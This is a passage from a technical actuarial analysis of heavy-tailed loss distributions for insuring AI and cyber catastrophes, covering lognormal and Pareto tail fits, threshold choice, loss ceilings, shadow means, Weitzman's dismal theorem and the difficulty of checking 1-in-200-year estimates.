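Under this splice, a loss of $5,000 billion or more has a probability of about 0.03%, still below the catalogue's 0.4%. No smooth tail from $100 billion upwards can match both the mean and the 0.4% probability. The catalogue matches both only because it has no losses between $100 billion and $5,000 billion, and none above $5,000 billion.

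This example assumed that ξ = 0.5. Raising ξ to 0.9, while reducing β to keep the mean the same, makes a loss of $50,000 billion about six times as likely. Splicing stops the small losses from determining the shape of the tail, but the analyst still needs some basis for choosing ξ.

### Heavy tails in the dark speculation model

*Dark Speculation* doesn't specify a severity distribution, but its mathematics excludes the lognormal. Carpenter and colleagues assume that losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, E(e^(sZ)), which gives the mean, variance and higher moments. Their proofs differentiate this function at s = 0, so it has to be finite on both sides of zero. For an exponential distribution with mean m, it is finite for every s below 1/m. For a lognormal or a distribution with a Pareto tail, it is infinite for every positive s, because e^(sx) grows faster than the density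 shrinks.

The formula λE(Z) for the mean annual loss is correct whenever mean severity is finite, and the variance formula is correct whenever the variance of severity is also finite. A lognormal meets both conditions, while a Pareto tail needs α above 1 for a finite mean and above 2 for a finite variance.

In the appendix, Carpenter and colleagues say that skipping scenario work distorts every moment of the estimated losses, and therefore estimates of the tail, assuming that moments can express the tail's properties. That assumption is hard to defend for a lognormal. Its moments are all finite, but other distributions have exactly the same moments, so even a complete list of them would not identify its tail.

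### Choosing the threshold

Ordinary losses distort the tail if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far leaves hardly any losses to fit. With ten losses above the threshold and an estimated α of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.5, which is too large to tell whether the mean is finite.

The rates in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on wars, famines, epidemics and similar disasters, give different values of the tail exponent α at different severities. Since 1500, events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred about 0.02 times a year, and the essay puts the rate for at least 10% at 0.002. Frequency falls tenfold when severity rises tenfold, so α is about 1 over this range. Events that killed at least 0.1% occurred only 0.08 times a year, compared with the 0.2 predicted by an α of 1, so α is only about 0.6 between 0.1% and 1%.

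An analyst who fitted a tail to the smaller events and extended it upwards would expect a 10% catastrophe every 200 years instead of every 500. Missing records of smaller disasters may explain some of the difference, since the essay finds signs of reporting bias. Only 11 events since 1500 meet the higher threshold, so that estimate of α is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3. Whatever the value of α, the true mean can't be infinite, because no event can kill more than 100% of people.

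Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range over which α or ξ stays roughly constant. They can also try each observed loss as the threshold and keep the one that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and observed curves. Neither method works on a catalogue of four fixed losses, where moving the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion raises the Hill estimate from 1.7 to 2.8 only because fewer scenarios remain.

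### Comparing the families

A quantile plot is a quick check on the fit. The analyst sorts the losses and plots each one against the loss that the fitted curve gives at the same percentile. A good fit produces a straight diagonal line, and points above the line at the upper end mean that the real tail is heavier than the fitted one. The comparison below for the catalogue uses the middle of each scenario's percentile range.

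| Scenario | Percentile | Loss in the catalogue | Loss on the fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.8th | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| B | 87.6th | $10 billion | $7.9 billion |
| C | 97.6th | $100 billion | $23 billion |
| D | 99.8th | $5,000 billion | $71 billion |

The curve follows A and B closely, and these make up 96% of events. An overall measure of fit could therefore look respectable.

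Some older graphical methods are unreliable. A Pareto density forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so researchers often drew a histogram on such axes and estimated the tail exponent from its slope. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood recovered 1.50, but straight lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave 0.39 and 0.19. Either estimate would have led an analyst to conclude wrongly that the mean was infinite.

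Maximum likelihood finds the best Pareto curve even if the data are not Pareto, and it gives no warning. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the threshold and the exponent.
2. Test the goodness of fit, and reject the Pareto tail if the p-value is 0.1 or less.
3. Compare the Pareto tail with other families using a likelihood ratio.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" applies its methods to 24 real data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws. It rules out the power law for some and finds it consistent with the data for others.

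The likelihood ratio in the third step is the difference between two log-likelihoods:

R = L(Pareto) − L(alternative)

A positive R favours the Pareto tail and a negative R favours the alternative, but R varies by chance from sample to sample. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which applies the test to the number of connections in networks, stresses that allowing for this variation greatly reduces wrong decisions. The usual method divides R by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences for individual observations. Suppose 25 large losses favour the Pareto by 0.02 each on average, with s = 0.3. Then R/(s√n) is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same average difference and the same s, a significant result would take about 860 losses.

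Large samples are necessary because the two tails look so alike. At a loss of x, a lognormal density falls like a Pareto density with tail exponent

(ln x − μ) / σ²

This exponent rises with the loss, whereas a true Pareto exponent stays constant. But if σ is about 3, the rise is only about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in the loss. To detect such a small change when α is near 1, an analyst would need roughly 100 losses at least ten times the threshold, and therefore more than 1,000 above the threshold itself, which is far more than anyone has for AI catastrophes.

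Simulating millions of events can't fill this gap, because n would then count computer draws instead of independent observations. The likelihood ratio would show only which curve better matches the underwriters' guesses.

### Fits to cyber losses and terrorist attacks

Of the events with a substantial loss record, cyber incidents are among the closest analogues to AI failures. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial database of incidents from 1987 to 2018. It divided the American incidents into four types and fitted distributions to the 3,978 with known losses.

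| Incident type | Known losses | Median | Mean | Largest | Fitted σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 2,016 | $28,572 | $4.6 million | $1 billion | 3.28 |
| Data breach | 610 | $202,500 | $11.8 million | $4 billion | 3.11 |
| Fraud and extortion | 1,137 | $137,817 | $11.9 million | $1.75 billion | 2.86 |
| IT error | 215 | $194,850 | $5.0 million | $200 million | 3.36 |

Chong and colleagues found that the lognormal fitted best for all four types. They compared distributions with the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, L is the maximum likelihood, and a lower score is better. They compared the lognormal only with the exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions, which all have lighter tails. The result shows that a heavier tail fits cyber losses better than these three do, but not that the lognormal fits better than a Pareto tail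 would. The criterion also scores the fit across the whole distribution, so the many small losses affect the score most, as in the catalogue.

IT errors are the most relevant type for an accidental AI failure, but their fit is based on the fewest losses. A σ of 3.36 implies a mean 286 times the median, while the recorded mean is only 26 times the median. The fit may still be right, because with σ that high, half of the expected loss comes from the largest 1 in 2,500 losses, and a sample of 215 will probably contain none of them. The fitted mean therefore depends on a part of the curve where there are no data.

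Losses are also known for fewer than 5% of the incidents in the four types, and these incidents may not be typical. The types differed significantly in statistical tests, which is a reason to fit AI accidents, frauds and attacks separately before combining them.

There is little reason to expect the catalogue's σ to match the σ from these fits. The cyber records include losses as small as $1, so their σ describes the whole range from trivial incidents to large ones, whereas the catalogue starts at $1 billion. A lognormal with the catalogue's fitted median of $1.8 billion and a σ of 3.1 gives a $5,000 billion loss a probability of about 0.5%, close to the catalogue's 0.4%, but its mean is about $220 billion.

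In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) studied more than 200,000 cyber complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural and suburban areas. Their algorithm joins a distribution for ordinary losses to a generalized Pareto tail and chooses the threshold automatically. They concluded that the mean loss is finite, so ξ is below 1, and they treat a finite mean as a necessary condition for insurance.

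That is encouraging for insurers of ordinary cybercrime. But each complaint comes from one person or company reporting its own damage, so the complaints can't show how heavy the tail would be for one failure that hit thousands of firms together. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different data and Chong and colleagues did not test a generalized Pareto tail. Dacorogna and colleagues cite two other studies that do disagree, one that found cyber losses very similar to other operational losses and one that found them different, and blame the disagreement on sparse data.

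Terrorism provides a longer record of rare, deliberate harm. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, using both power-law tails and alternatives because the true form was unknown. It estimated an 11% to 35% probability of at least one attack as large as September 11 during that period, so the attack was not a statistical outlier. If attacks are independent, that range corresponds to a chance per attack of between about 1 in 114,000 and 1 in 31,000, an uncertainty of almost a factor of four even with more than 13,000 events.

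The independence assumption is disputed. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the paper and its published discussion, reports that the discussants questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent and identically distributed. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also raises the difficulty of predicting rare events from history alone. Both objections are stronger for AI, because AI systems change faster than terrorist groups and one model can cause many failures.

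### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process that does not use AI and adjusting it. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, for example, the analyst could start with the picking times of older robots. To allow for new kinds of failure, the analyst adds a small probability ε that the result comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead:

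F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) F_lookalike(x) + ε F_tail(x)

The tail could be a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ by judging how prone the AI system is to rare failures, and the analyst revises both as data arrive. In a second version of the method, the analyst starts with the old distribution unchanged, refits it to the new data, and switches to a heavier-tailed family if the old distribution stops fitting.

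Borrowing the body of the distribution is sensible because ordinary delays and errors soon produce enough data to correct a bad choice. A bad choice of tail is harder to detect. Suppose 2% of events fall in the tail (ε = 2%) and the tail's scale parameter β is $100 billion. If the shape parameter ξ is 0.5, tail events cost $200 billion on average and add $4 billion to the overall mean. If ξ is 0.9, they cost $1,000 billion on average and add $20 billion. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. The other 98% of events are the same in all three cases, so years of normal operation would not show which value of ξ was correct.

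Perrier simulates a toy logistics business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. In the first simulation, which links the stages with a copula, replacing all three with AI lowers the 95% value at risk from 42.8 to 30.6 but raises the expected shortfall from 50.5 to 63.1, in arbitrary units of cost or time. In the second, where stages move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, both measures rise, to 166.6 and 210.8. Perrier concludes that AI typically improves the average but makes the tail heavier. However, the heavier tail was an input to the simulations, and the average also got slightly worse in the second one.

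A heavy-tailed family does not guarantee large losses unless its scale is also right, and one of the assumed tails has too small a scale. AI forecasts normally have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and in 2% of cases the error comes from a lognormal with μ = 1 and σ = 0.8. The lognormal errors, which Perrier describes as extreme, have a median of 2.7 points and a mean of 3.7, so they are usually smaller than the ordinary errors. Only about 5% of them exceed 10 points, compared with 32% of the ordinary errors.

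The lookalike method has no evidence of its own for the tail, but an analyst could supply some of what it needs. Scenarios can provide a value for ε. In the four-scenario catalogue, for example, losses of $100 billion or more make up 4.4% of events, and stating that figure at least lets other underwriters challenge the assumption. The best available option for ξ is probably a range of values taken from several kinds of real disaster, including some in which a single cause affected many victims. The analyst would then have to argue that AI failures spread in a similar way and report how the results change across the range.

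## How the largest loss is bounded relative to the mean

A lognormal distribution has no maximum, so the ratio of the largest possible loss to the mean is infinite. For a finite ratio, the largest loss can be defined as a high quantile of severity, the largest loss in a stated number of events, or a ceiling that no loss can exceed.

### The ratio for a lognormal

The q quantile of a lognormal loss is exp(μ + z_q σ), and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the first by the second removes μ:

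quantile / mean = exp(σz_q − σ²/2)

The ratio therefore depends only on σ and the chosen quantile, so it is the same whether a typical event costs $1 million or $1 billion. The normal quantile z is 2.326 at 99% and 3.090 at 99.9%.

| σ | 99% loss ÷ mean | 99.9% loss ÷ mean | Share of events that cost less than the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 60% |
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 69% |
| 2 | 14 | 65 | 84% |
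| 3 | 12 | 118 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 78 | 98% |

If the mean loss is $10 billion and σ is 2, one event in 100 costs more than about $142 billion, and one in 1,000 costs more than about $654 billion.

The ratio of the quantile to the mean rises with σ at first and then falls. The log of the quantile grows in proportion to σ, while the log of the mean grows with σ², so the mean eventually reaches the quantile. At σ = 4.65, the mean equals the 99th percentile, so 99% of events cause losses below the mean.

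The slope of σz − σ²/2 with respect to σ is z − σ, so the ratio peaks at exp(z²/2), where σ = z. For any σ, a lognormal's 99th percentile is therefore at most about 15 times its mean, and its 99.9th percentile is at most about 118.5 times its mean.

An analyst can use this bound without estimating σ, which is difficult to do. If severity is lognormal with a mean of $10 billion, the 99.9th-percentile loss is at most about $1.2 trillion. The bound rises with the quantile, reaching about 1,000 times the mean at the 99.99th percentile.

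### Markov's inequality

A much older result, Markov's inequality, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For any loss X that can't be negative,

P(X ≥ x) ≤ E(X) / x

Events with losses of at least x contribute at least x × P(X ≥ x) to the mean, and the other events contribute at least zero, so x is at most the mean divided by P(X ≥ x). For example, x is at most 100 times the mean if 1% of events have losses that large, and at most 1,000 times the mean if 0.1% do.

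At the 99th percentile, a loss reaches Markov's limit of 100 times the mean only if 99% of events cause no loss and the other 1% all cause a loss of exactly that size. Real losses are more spread out, so the limit is usually far too high. Assuming that losses are lognormal lowers the limit at the 99.9th percentile from 1,000 to 119 times the mean, but this lower limit may be too low if the assumption is wrong.

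### Testing the bound on the catalogue

The four-scenario catalogue breaks the lognormal bound. Its mean severity is $26.3 billion, and scenario D costs $5,000 billion, 190 times the mean. D makes up 0.4% of events, so its loss is the catalogue's 99.9th percentile.

| Estimate of the 99.9% loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted lognormal | 23 × fitted mean of $4.1 billion | $94 billion |
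| Fitted ratio with the catalogue's mean | 23 × $26.3 billion | $605 billion |
| Highest lognormal ratio with the catalogue's mean | 118.5 × $26.3 billion | $3,100 billion |
| The catalogue | Scenario D | $5,000 billion |
| Markov's limit | 1,000 × $26.3 billion | $26,300 billion |

The fitted figure is too low by a factor of more than 50. The fitted mean is too low by a factor of about six, and correcting it still leaves an estimate about an eighth of the cost of D. Even the most extreme lognormal with the correct mean gives an estimate below the cost of D.

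Markov's inequality holds here only because the table uses the catalogue's true mean. Most runs of 1,000 simulated years do not include D. The mean severity in such a run would be about $6.4 billion, which puts Markov's limit at $6,400 billion. That happens to cover D, but the limit would be the same if D cost $50,000 billion, because D is not in the run.

Dividing the largest observed loss by the average is also unreliable. The largest of n losses can never exceed n times their average, because the other losses can't be negative. With 20 incidents, the ratio cannot exceed 20, even if the true distribution regularly produces losses hundreds of times the mean.

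The largest of n losses can be at most n times their mean. This limit matters in practice when losses are heavy-tailed, because one loss can make up most of a very large total, as *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes in an appendix. If a sample includes such a loss, its largest loss divided by its mean will be close to n, so the ratio will depend more on the number of losses in the sample than on the risk.

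### A heavier tail can have a lower ratio

For a Pareto loss with a minimum of x_min, the q quantile is x_min(1 − q)^(−1/α), and the mean is αx_min/(α − 1) if α is above 1. The ratio is

quantile / mean = [(α − 1)/α] × (1 − q)^(−1/α)

A lower α means a heavier tail. The table uses a minimum loss of $1 billion.

| α | Mean | 99% loss | 99% ratio | 99.9% loss | 99.9% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
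| 2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | 5 | $32 billion | 16 |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $22 billion | 7 | $100 billion | 33 |
| 1.2 | $6 billion | $46 billion | 8 | $316 billion | 53 |
| 1.05 | $21 billion | $80 billion | 4 | $720 billion | 34 |

Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.05 multiplies the mean by seven and the 99% loss by almost four, so the ratio of the 99% loss to the mean falls by almost half. An insurer that chose the risk with the lower ratio would therefore take on both a higher mean loss and a higher 99% loss.

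The same thing can happen between distribution families. The 99.9% ratio is 65 for a lognormal with σ = 2 and 33 for a Pareto with α = 1.5. If both have a mean of $10 billion, the lognormal's 99.9% loss is almost twice as large. The order reverses further into the tail, where the loss exceeded by one event in a million is about $18 trillion for the lognormal and $33 trillion for the Pareto. A ratio at one quantile describes only one point on the curve, so an analyst needs to report it with the mean in dollars and, if possible, the ratio at a second, rarer quantile.

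### The largest of n events

An analyst may prefer to estimate the largest loss from the next n events. If the events are independent and F(x) is the chance that any one of them causes a loss of at most x, the chance that all n losses are at most x is F(x)ⁿ. The median of the largest loss is the x at which this chance equals one half, which is the 2^(−1/n) quantile of severity. For 1,000 events, this is roughly the 99.93rd percentile.

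The table gives the median of the largest loss as a multiple of the true mean, for three lognormals.

| Number of events | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 81 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 276 | 603 |

With 10,000 events, an error of 0.5 in σ changes the ratio by a factor of two or three. With 100 events, the same error barely changes the ratio when σ is about 2, because the ratio is close to its peak. But the mean still changes, so the largest loss can change substantially. If σ is 2.5 instead of 2 and the median event costs $1 billion, the ratio for 100 events rises from 19 to 21, while the largest loss rises from about $138 billion to $471 billion.

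Errors of that size are hard to avoid. The standard error of σ is about σ/√(2n), so an estimate of 2 from 50 independent losses has a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Over that range, the 99.9% loss goes from 39 to 93 times the mean. If the median is again $1 billion, that loss goes from $140 billion to $1,660 billion.

The number of events should also correspond to a realistic length of time. The four-scenario catalogue has 0.1255 events a year, so 100 events would take about 800 years, and 40 years would produce about five. For a lognormal with σ = 2, the largest of five events has a median of only 1.3 times the mean, and the chance that any of them exceeds the 99.9th-percentile loss is 0.5%. A society could therefore go decades without seeing a loss far above the mean and learn almost nothing about whether one is possible.

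### Ceilings

Every real loss has an upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) list several such limits in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and an earthquake cannot do more damage than its energy allows. A company cannot lose more than its capitalisation, although the harm it causes to others can be much larger. Reinsurance contracts have caps too, but a reinsurer raises its maximum loss with each contract it sells on the same source of risk.

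A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite even when a Pareto tail has an α of 1 or less. Suppose losses start at $1 billion, and the analyst cuts the distribution off at a ceiling H and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The mean is then as follows.

| α | No ceiling | Ceiling of $100 trillion | Ceiling of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $2.99 billion | $3.00 billion |
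| 1 | Infinite | $11.5 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 0.5 | Infinite | $316 billion | $1,000 billion |

When α is 1.5, the ceiling makes almost no difference to the mean. When α is 0.5, the mean is the square root of the product of the minimum and the ceiling. With a minimum of $1 billion and a ceiling of $100 trillion, that is about $316 billion. Raising the ceiling tenfold more than triples the mean, but the median stays at about $4 billion, so no one could use ordinary losses to choose between the two ceilings. The 99th percentile rises from $5.8 trillion to $8.3 trillion, which is proportionally a much smaller increase than the mean's.

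Ceilings of $100 trillion and $1,000 trillion are both defensible. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so $100 trillion is close to one year of output. A catastrophe can reduce output for many years, and nine years of output come to about $1,000 trillion. If the analyst counts deaths, world population gives a firmer ceiling, but in dollars that ceiling could be anywhere from $400 trillion to $80,000 trillion, depending on the value placed on each death.

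### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo wanted to account for a ceiling while still using the statistical methods developed for unlimited tails. They start with a quantity whose ceiling is far above anything observed. The data then appear to have a Pareto tail, and if the estimated α is below 1, the mean wrongly appears to be infinite.

They stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. For a loss Y between a minimum L and a ceiling H, the stretched loss is

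Z = L − H ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

With a minimum of $1 billion and a ceiling of $100 trillion, the transformation turns a $1 trillion loss into about $1.005 trillion, so losses in the observed range barely change. A $50 trillion loss becomes $69 trillion, a $99 trillion loss becomes about $460 trillion, and a loss at the ceiling becomes infinite. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto tail to the transformed losses, then reverses the transformation to find the mean of the original losses. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

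If the tail starts at L and has scale β and exponent α, the shadow mean is

L + (H − L) × e^(αβ/H) × (αβ/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, αβ/H)

where Γ(s, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from x to infinity. A Pareto that starts at $1 billion with α = 0.5 corresponds to β = $2 billion. The formula then gives about $560 billion for the $100 trillion ceiling.

Taleb and Cirillo compare their method with two simpler ones. Hard truncation, used in the ceiling table above, spreads the probability above the ceiling over the losses below it. An absorbing barrier counts every loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling. The three means for the same Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 are as follows.

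| Method | Ceiling of $100 trillion | Ceiling of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard truncation | $316 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Shadow mean | $560 billion | $1,770 billion |
| Absorbing barrier | $631 billion | $2,000 billion |

Taleb and Cirillo object that truncation makes the density drop suddenly to zero. They also write that it gives a higher mean than their method, particularly when α is below 1. But with the same α, minimum and ceiling, their formula gives the higher mean, although refitting a truncated model to the same data could change its α. The choice of method changes the mean by a factor of up to two, while a tenfold change in the ceiling changes it by a factor of more than three.

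The method works best where the ceiling is well known, as with deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to war casualties. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 casualties, the shadow standard deviation is 308 million, about three times the sample figure. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) does the same for pandemics, with world population as the ceiling. Both show how much tail risk an ordinary sample average or spread can leave out. For dollar losses from AI, the analyst would have to choose the ceiling as well as estimate α, and the shadow mean would depend heavily on both.

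### Whether reversible damage has a lower ceiling

World output may be far too high a ceiling for harm done through software. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, argues that cyber losses stay small because people can undo the damage quickly. He mainly compares two power cuts. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Crews had to repair or replace more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers after Ida, whereas engineers can often reverse a cyberattack from a few places.

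Johansmeyer found 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each of which affected many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. Together they cost $310.4 billion, or $14.8 billion each on average. Losses in the worst year, 2003, were nearly $120 billion, so the largest event cost at most about eight times the mean. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) updates the total to about $350 billion and describes cataclysmic events as unlikely.

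Johansmeyer also says that the $3.5 trillion cyber scenario from Lloyd's is hard to believe, since it would cost more than ten times as much as all 21 events in his record combined. The mildest version, a $2.2 trillion loss once in 30 years, would add about $73 billion a year to the expected loss, compared with $12.4 billion a year in his record. If the true mean severity were $14.8 billion, then by Markov's inequality a loss of $2.2 trillion could occur at most once in about 180 years.

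But a 25-year record can't establish the true mean, because it has about a 43% chance of missing a 1-in-30-year event altogether. Lloyd's also counts five years of lost GDP, a broader measure than most loss estimates for past attacks. The comparison is a reason to doubt the Lloyd's frequency, but it doesn't rule out such a loss.

Reversibility shortens recovery time, but other factors also determine the size of a loss. A six-hour outage can still be very expensive if enough businesses depend on the same service. Johansmeyer says that quick repair "appears to have created an upper limit", but he gives no figure for it, and future losses could exceed the largest so far. His evidence supports a lower typical loss more strongly than it supports a lower maximum.

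Repair also depends on money. The later article *Bad decisions have consequences* (Johansmeyer, 2025) says that insurance capital helps make attacks reversible, and links its availability to climate risk. If a series of natural disasters used up that capital, the same attack could do more lasting damage, so the supposed ceiling on losses would vary with how much capital was available.

Some AI harms may be irreversible. *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, an article in *Actuarial Review*, reports a talk by Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, who cited the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering his children. According to Fung, OpenAI could block the claim from appearing but could not erase it. This case is far smaller than a catastrophe, but it is an example of a failure that restoring a backup does not repair.

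*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, an article from the American Academy of Actuaries, gives some support to Johansmeyer's view. It describes six extreme cyber scenarios whose modelled losses are large but generally insurable. The article also stresses that the uncertainty is significant.

### The dismal theorem

Economists had a similar argument about climate change, where the worst possible loss is also unknown. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under this theorem, when an analyst has to learn the spread of possible outcomes from finite data, the expected loss from a catastrophe can become arbitrarily large unless something outside the data limits the damage.

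The simplest version has four steps:

1. The logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed, with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s.
2. An economist estimates s from n observations. Before seeing them, the economist gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), a choice that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.
3. The observations never determine s exactly. Averaging over the values that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student t-distribution, whose tail falls only as a power.
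4. An extra unit of consumption becomes exponentially more valuable as the logarithm of consumption falls. The exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.

The expected loss is still infinite with any finite amount of data. Weitzman makes it finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value of a statistical life (the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk). If that value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of current consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. Weitzman thinks the value for civilisation as a whole could be much higher, and the expected loss grows without limit as the value rises.

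The third step applies directly to a lognormal loss whose σ is uncertain. Suppose the median loss is $1 billion and an analyst estimates σ = 2 from ten independent losses, using the weighting with k = 1.

| What the analyst knows about σ | 99.9% loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| σ is exactly 2 | $483 billion | $7.4 billion |
| An estimate of 2 from 50 losses | $680 billion | Infinite |
| An estimate of 2 from ten losses | $4,000 billion | Infinite |

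For any known σ, the 99.9% loss is less than 119 times the mean. When σ is uncertain, this bound is useless because the mean becomes infinite: very large values of σ always have some probability, and the lognormal mean grows as exp(σ²/2). The 99.9% loss stays finite, though it rises about eightfold when the estimate rests on ten losses. The quantile is therefore a more reliable measure of the worst plausible severity than a multiple of the mean.

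Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong conditions, not just a fat tail. The harm from lost consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall too slowly to offset that growth. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and a constant a measures aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite if k + 2 is greater than a, so it is finite with k = 1.5 and a = 2.5 but infinite with k = 1 and a = 3.5.

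Nordhaus also considers the first condition unrealistic. Under the utility function that Weitzman uses, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

That objection doesn't apply when an analyst measures losses in dollars, because the lognormal calculation doesn't involve utility. A loss is already the exponential of a normally distributed quantity, so uncertainty about σ is enough to make the mean infinite. Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem doesn't hold if the uncertain quantity has a finite upper limit, does apply. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to suggest a limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

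Weitzman had anticipated this in his 2009 paper. Any limit replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number may depend heavily on a limit nobody can justify. The only exception he accepts is strong prior knowledge that total damage cannot exceed some amount. An insurer has that knowledge about its own payment on a capped policy, but a government trying to estimate the total harm from an AI catastrophe does not. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics, so disproving the infinity would not settle the matter for him.

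Nordhaus offers a practical way to find out how much a limit matters. An engineer writing a building code might set the required distance from a fault by planning first for the 100-year earthquake, then for the 1,000-year earthquake, then for rarer ones. If the distance levels off, the tail matters but the problem has an answer, and Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the problem has no answer, and he calls this strong tail dominance.

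An analyst can check how much the mean depends on the ceiling on AI losses by raising the ceiling tenfold and recalculating the mean. With a Pareto tail of α = 1.5, the mean barely changes, so the largest loss can be usefully summarized as a multiple of it. With α = 0.5, the mean more than triples with each tenfold increase, so the analyst should report the quantile and the ceiling in dollars rather than as multiples of the mean.

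## How simulated tail estimates have compared with real disasters

An estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss is a forecast that anyone could in principle compare with actual losses, but the comparison would take longer than anyone can wait.

### Why a 1-in-200-year loss is hard to check

Suppose an insurer estimates its 1-in-200-year loss at $3 billion, and no larger loss occurs in the next fifty years. The chance of this is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, if the estimate is right, and 61% if losses above $3 billion are twice as likely each year. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would be only 56% sure of the lower one after the fifty years.

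A larger loss wouldn't settle the matter either, because even if the estimate is right, there is a 22% chance of at least one such loss within fifty years. At the doubled rate, the chance of seeing no such loss would take about 300 years to fall to 5%, and by then the insurer's business would have changed completely.

Analysts can get more years of data by pooling portfolios. Forty independent portfolios tracked for fifty years give 2,000 portfolio-years, which should contain 10 losses above the estimated 1-in-200-year level if the estimates are right and 20 if the true rate is double. The chance of seeing 16 or more is 5% if the estimates are right and 84% if the true rate is double. But one hurricane or faulty software update can hit many portfolios at once, and the forty then provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent portfolios. Counting exceedances also ignores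 how far each loss goes beyond the threshold.

Profit is a more convenient test, and Trout relies on it when he reviews how insurers have priced catastrophes. He measures it by the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), which he says insurers usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. But an insurer can meet that target in most years even if it has badly mispriced the tail. Suppose an insurer collects $60 million a year, pays $25 million in ordinary claims, and expects a $3 billion catastrophe once in a hundred years. Its expected claims are $55 million a year, so it should make money. If the catastrophe actually comes once in fifty years, expected claims are $85 million a year, and the insurer should expect to lose $25 million a year on average. Yet its loss ratio in every year without a catastrophe is 42%, which is within the target range.

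### Hurricanes and earthquakes

Clark and colleagues describe natural catastrophe models as having four parts: a catalogue of possible events, formulas for the strength of the wind or shaking at each place, damage functions, and a financial module that calculates what insurers pay. Modellers can test the last three with a single real hurricane by entering its actual track and comparing the modelled loss with the claims. This test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the catalogue, which contains the frequencies and the largest events, and the tail estimate depends heavily on those.

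The financial module can be wrong even when the physics is right. In California, between 10% and 30% of policyholders buy earthquake cover, depending on how recently a major earthquake struck. If a model used 10% when the true share was 30%, its estimate of the insured loss would be a third of the real figure.

Clark and colleagues say that insurers have withstood recent catastrophes better since they adopted these models after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Their own figures do not clearly support this. They report that catastrophes left 53 American property and casualty insurers financially impaired between 1969 and 2012, or little more than one a year, with peaks after Andrew and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Another 18 American companies became impaired in the five years or less from the start of 2021, 14 of them based in Florida or Louisiana.

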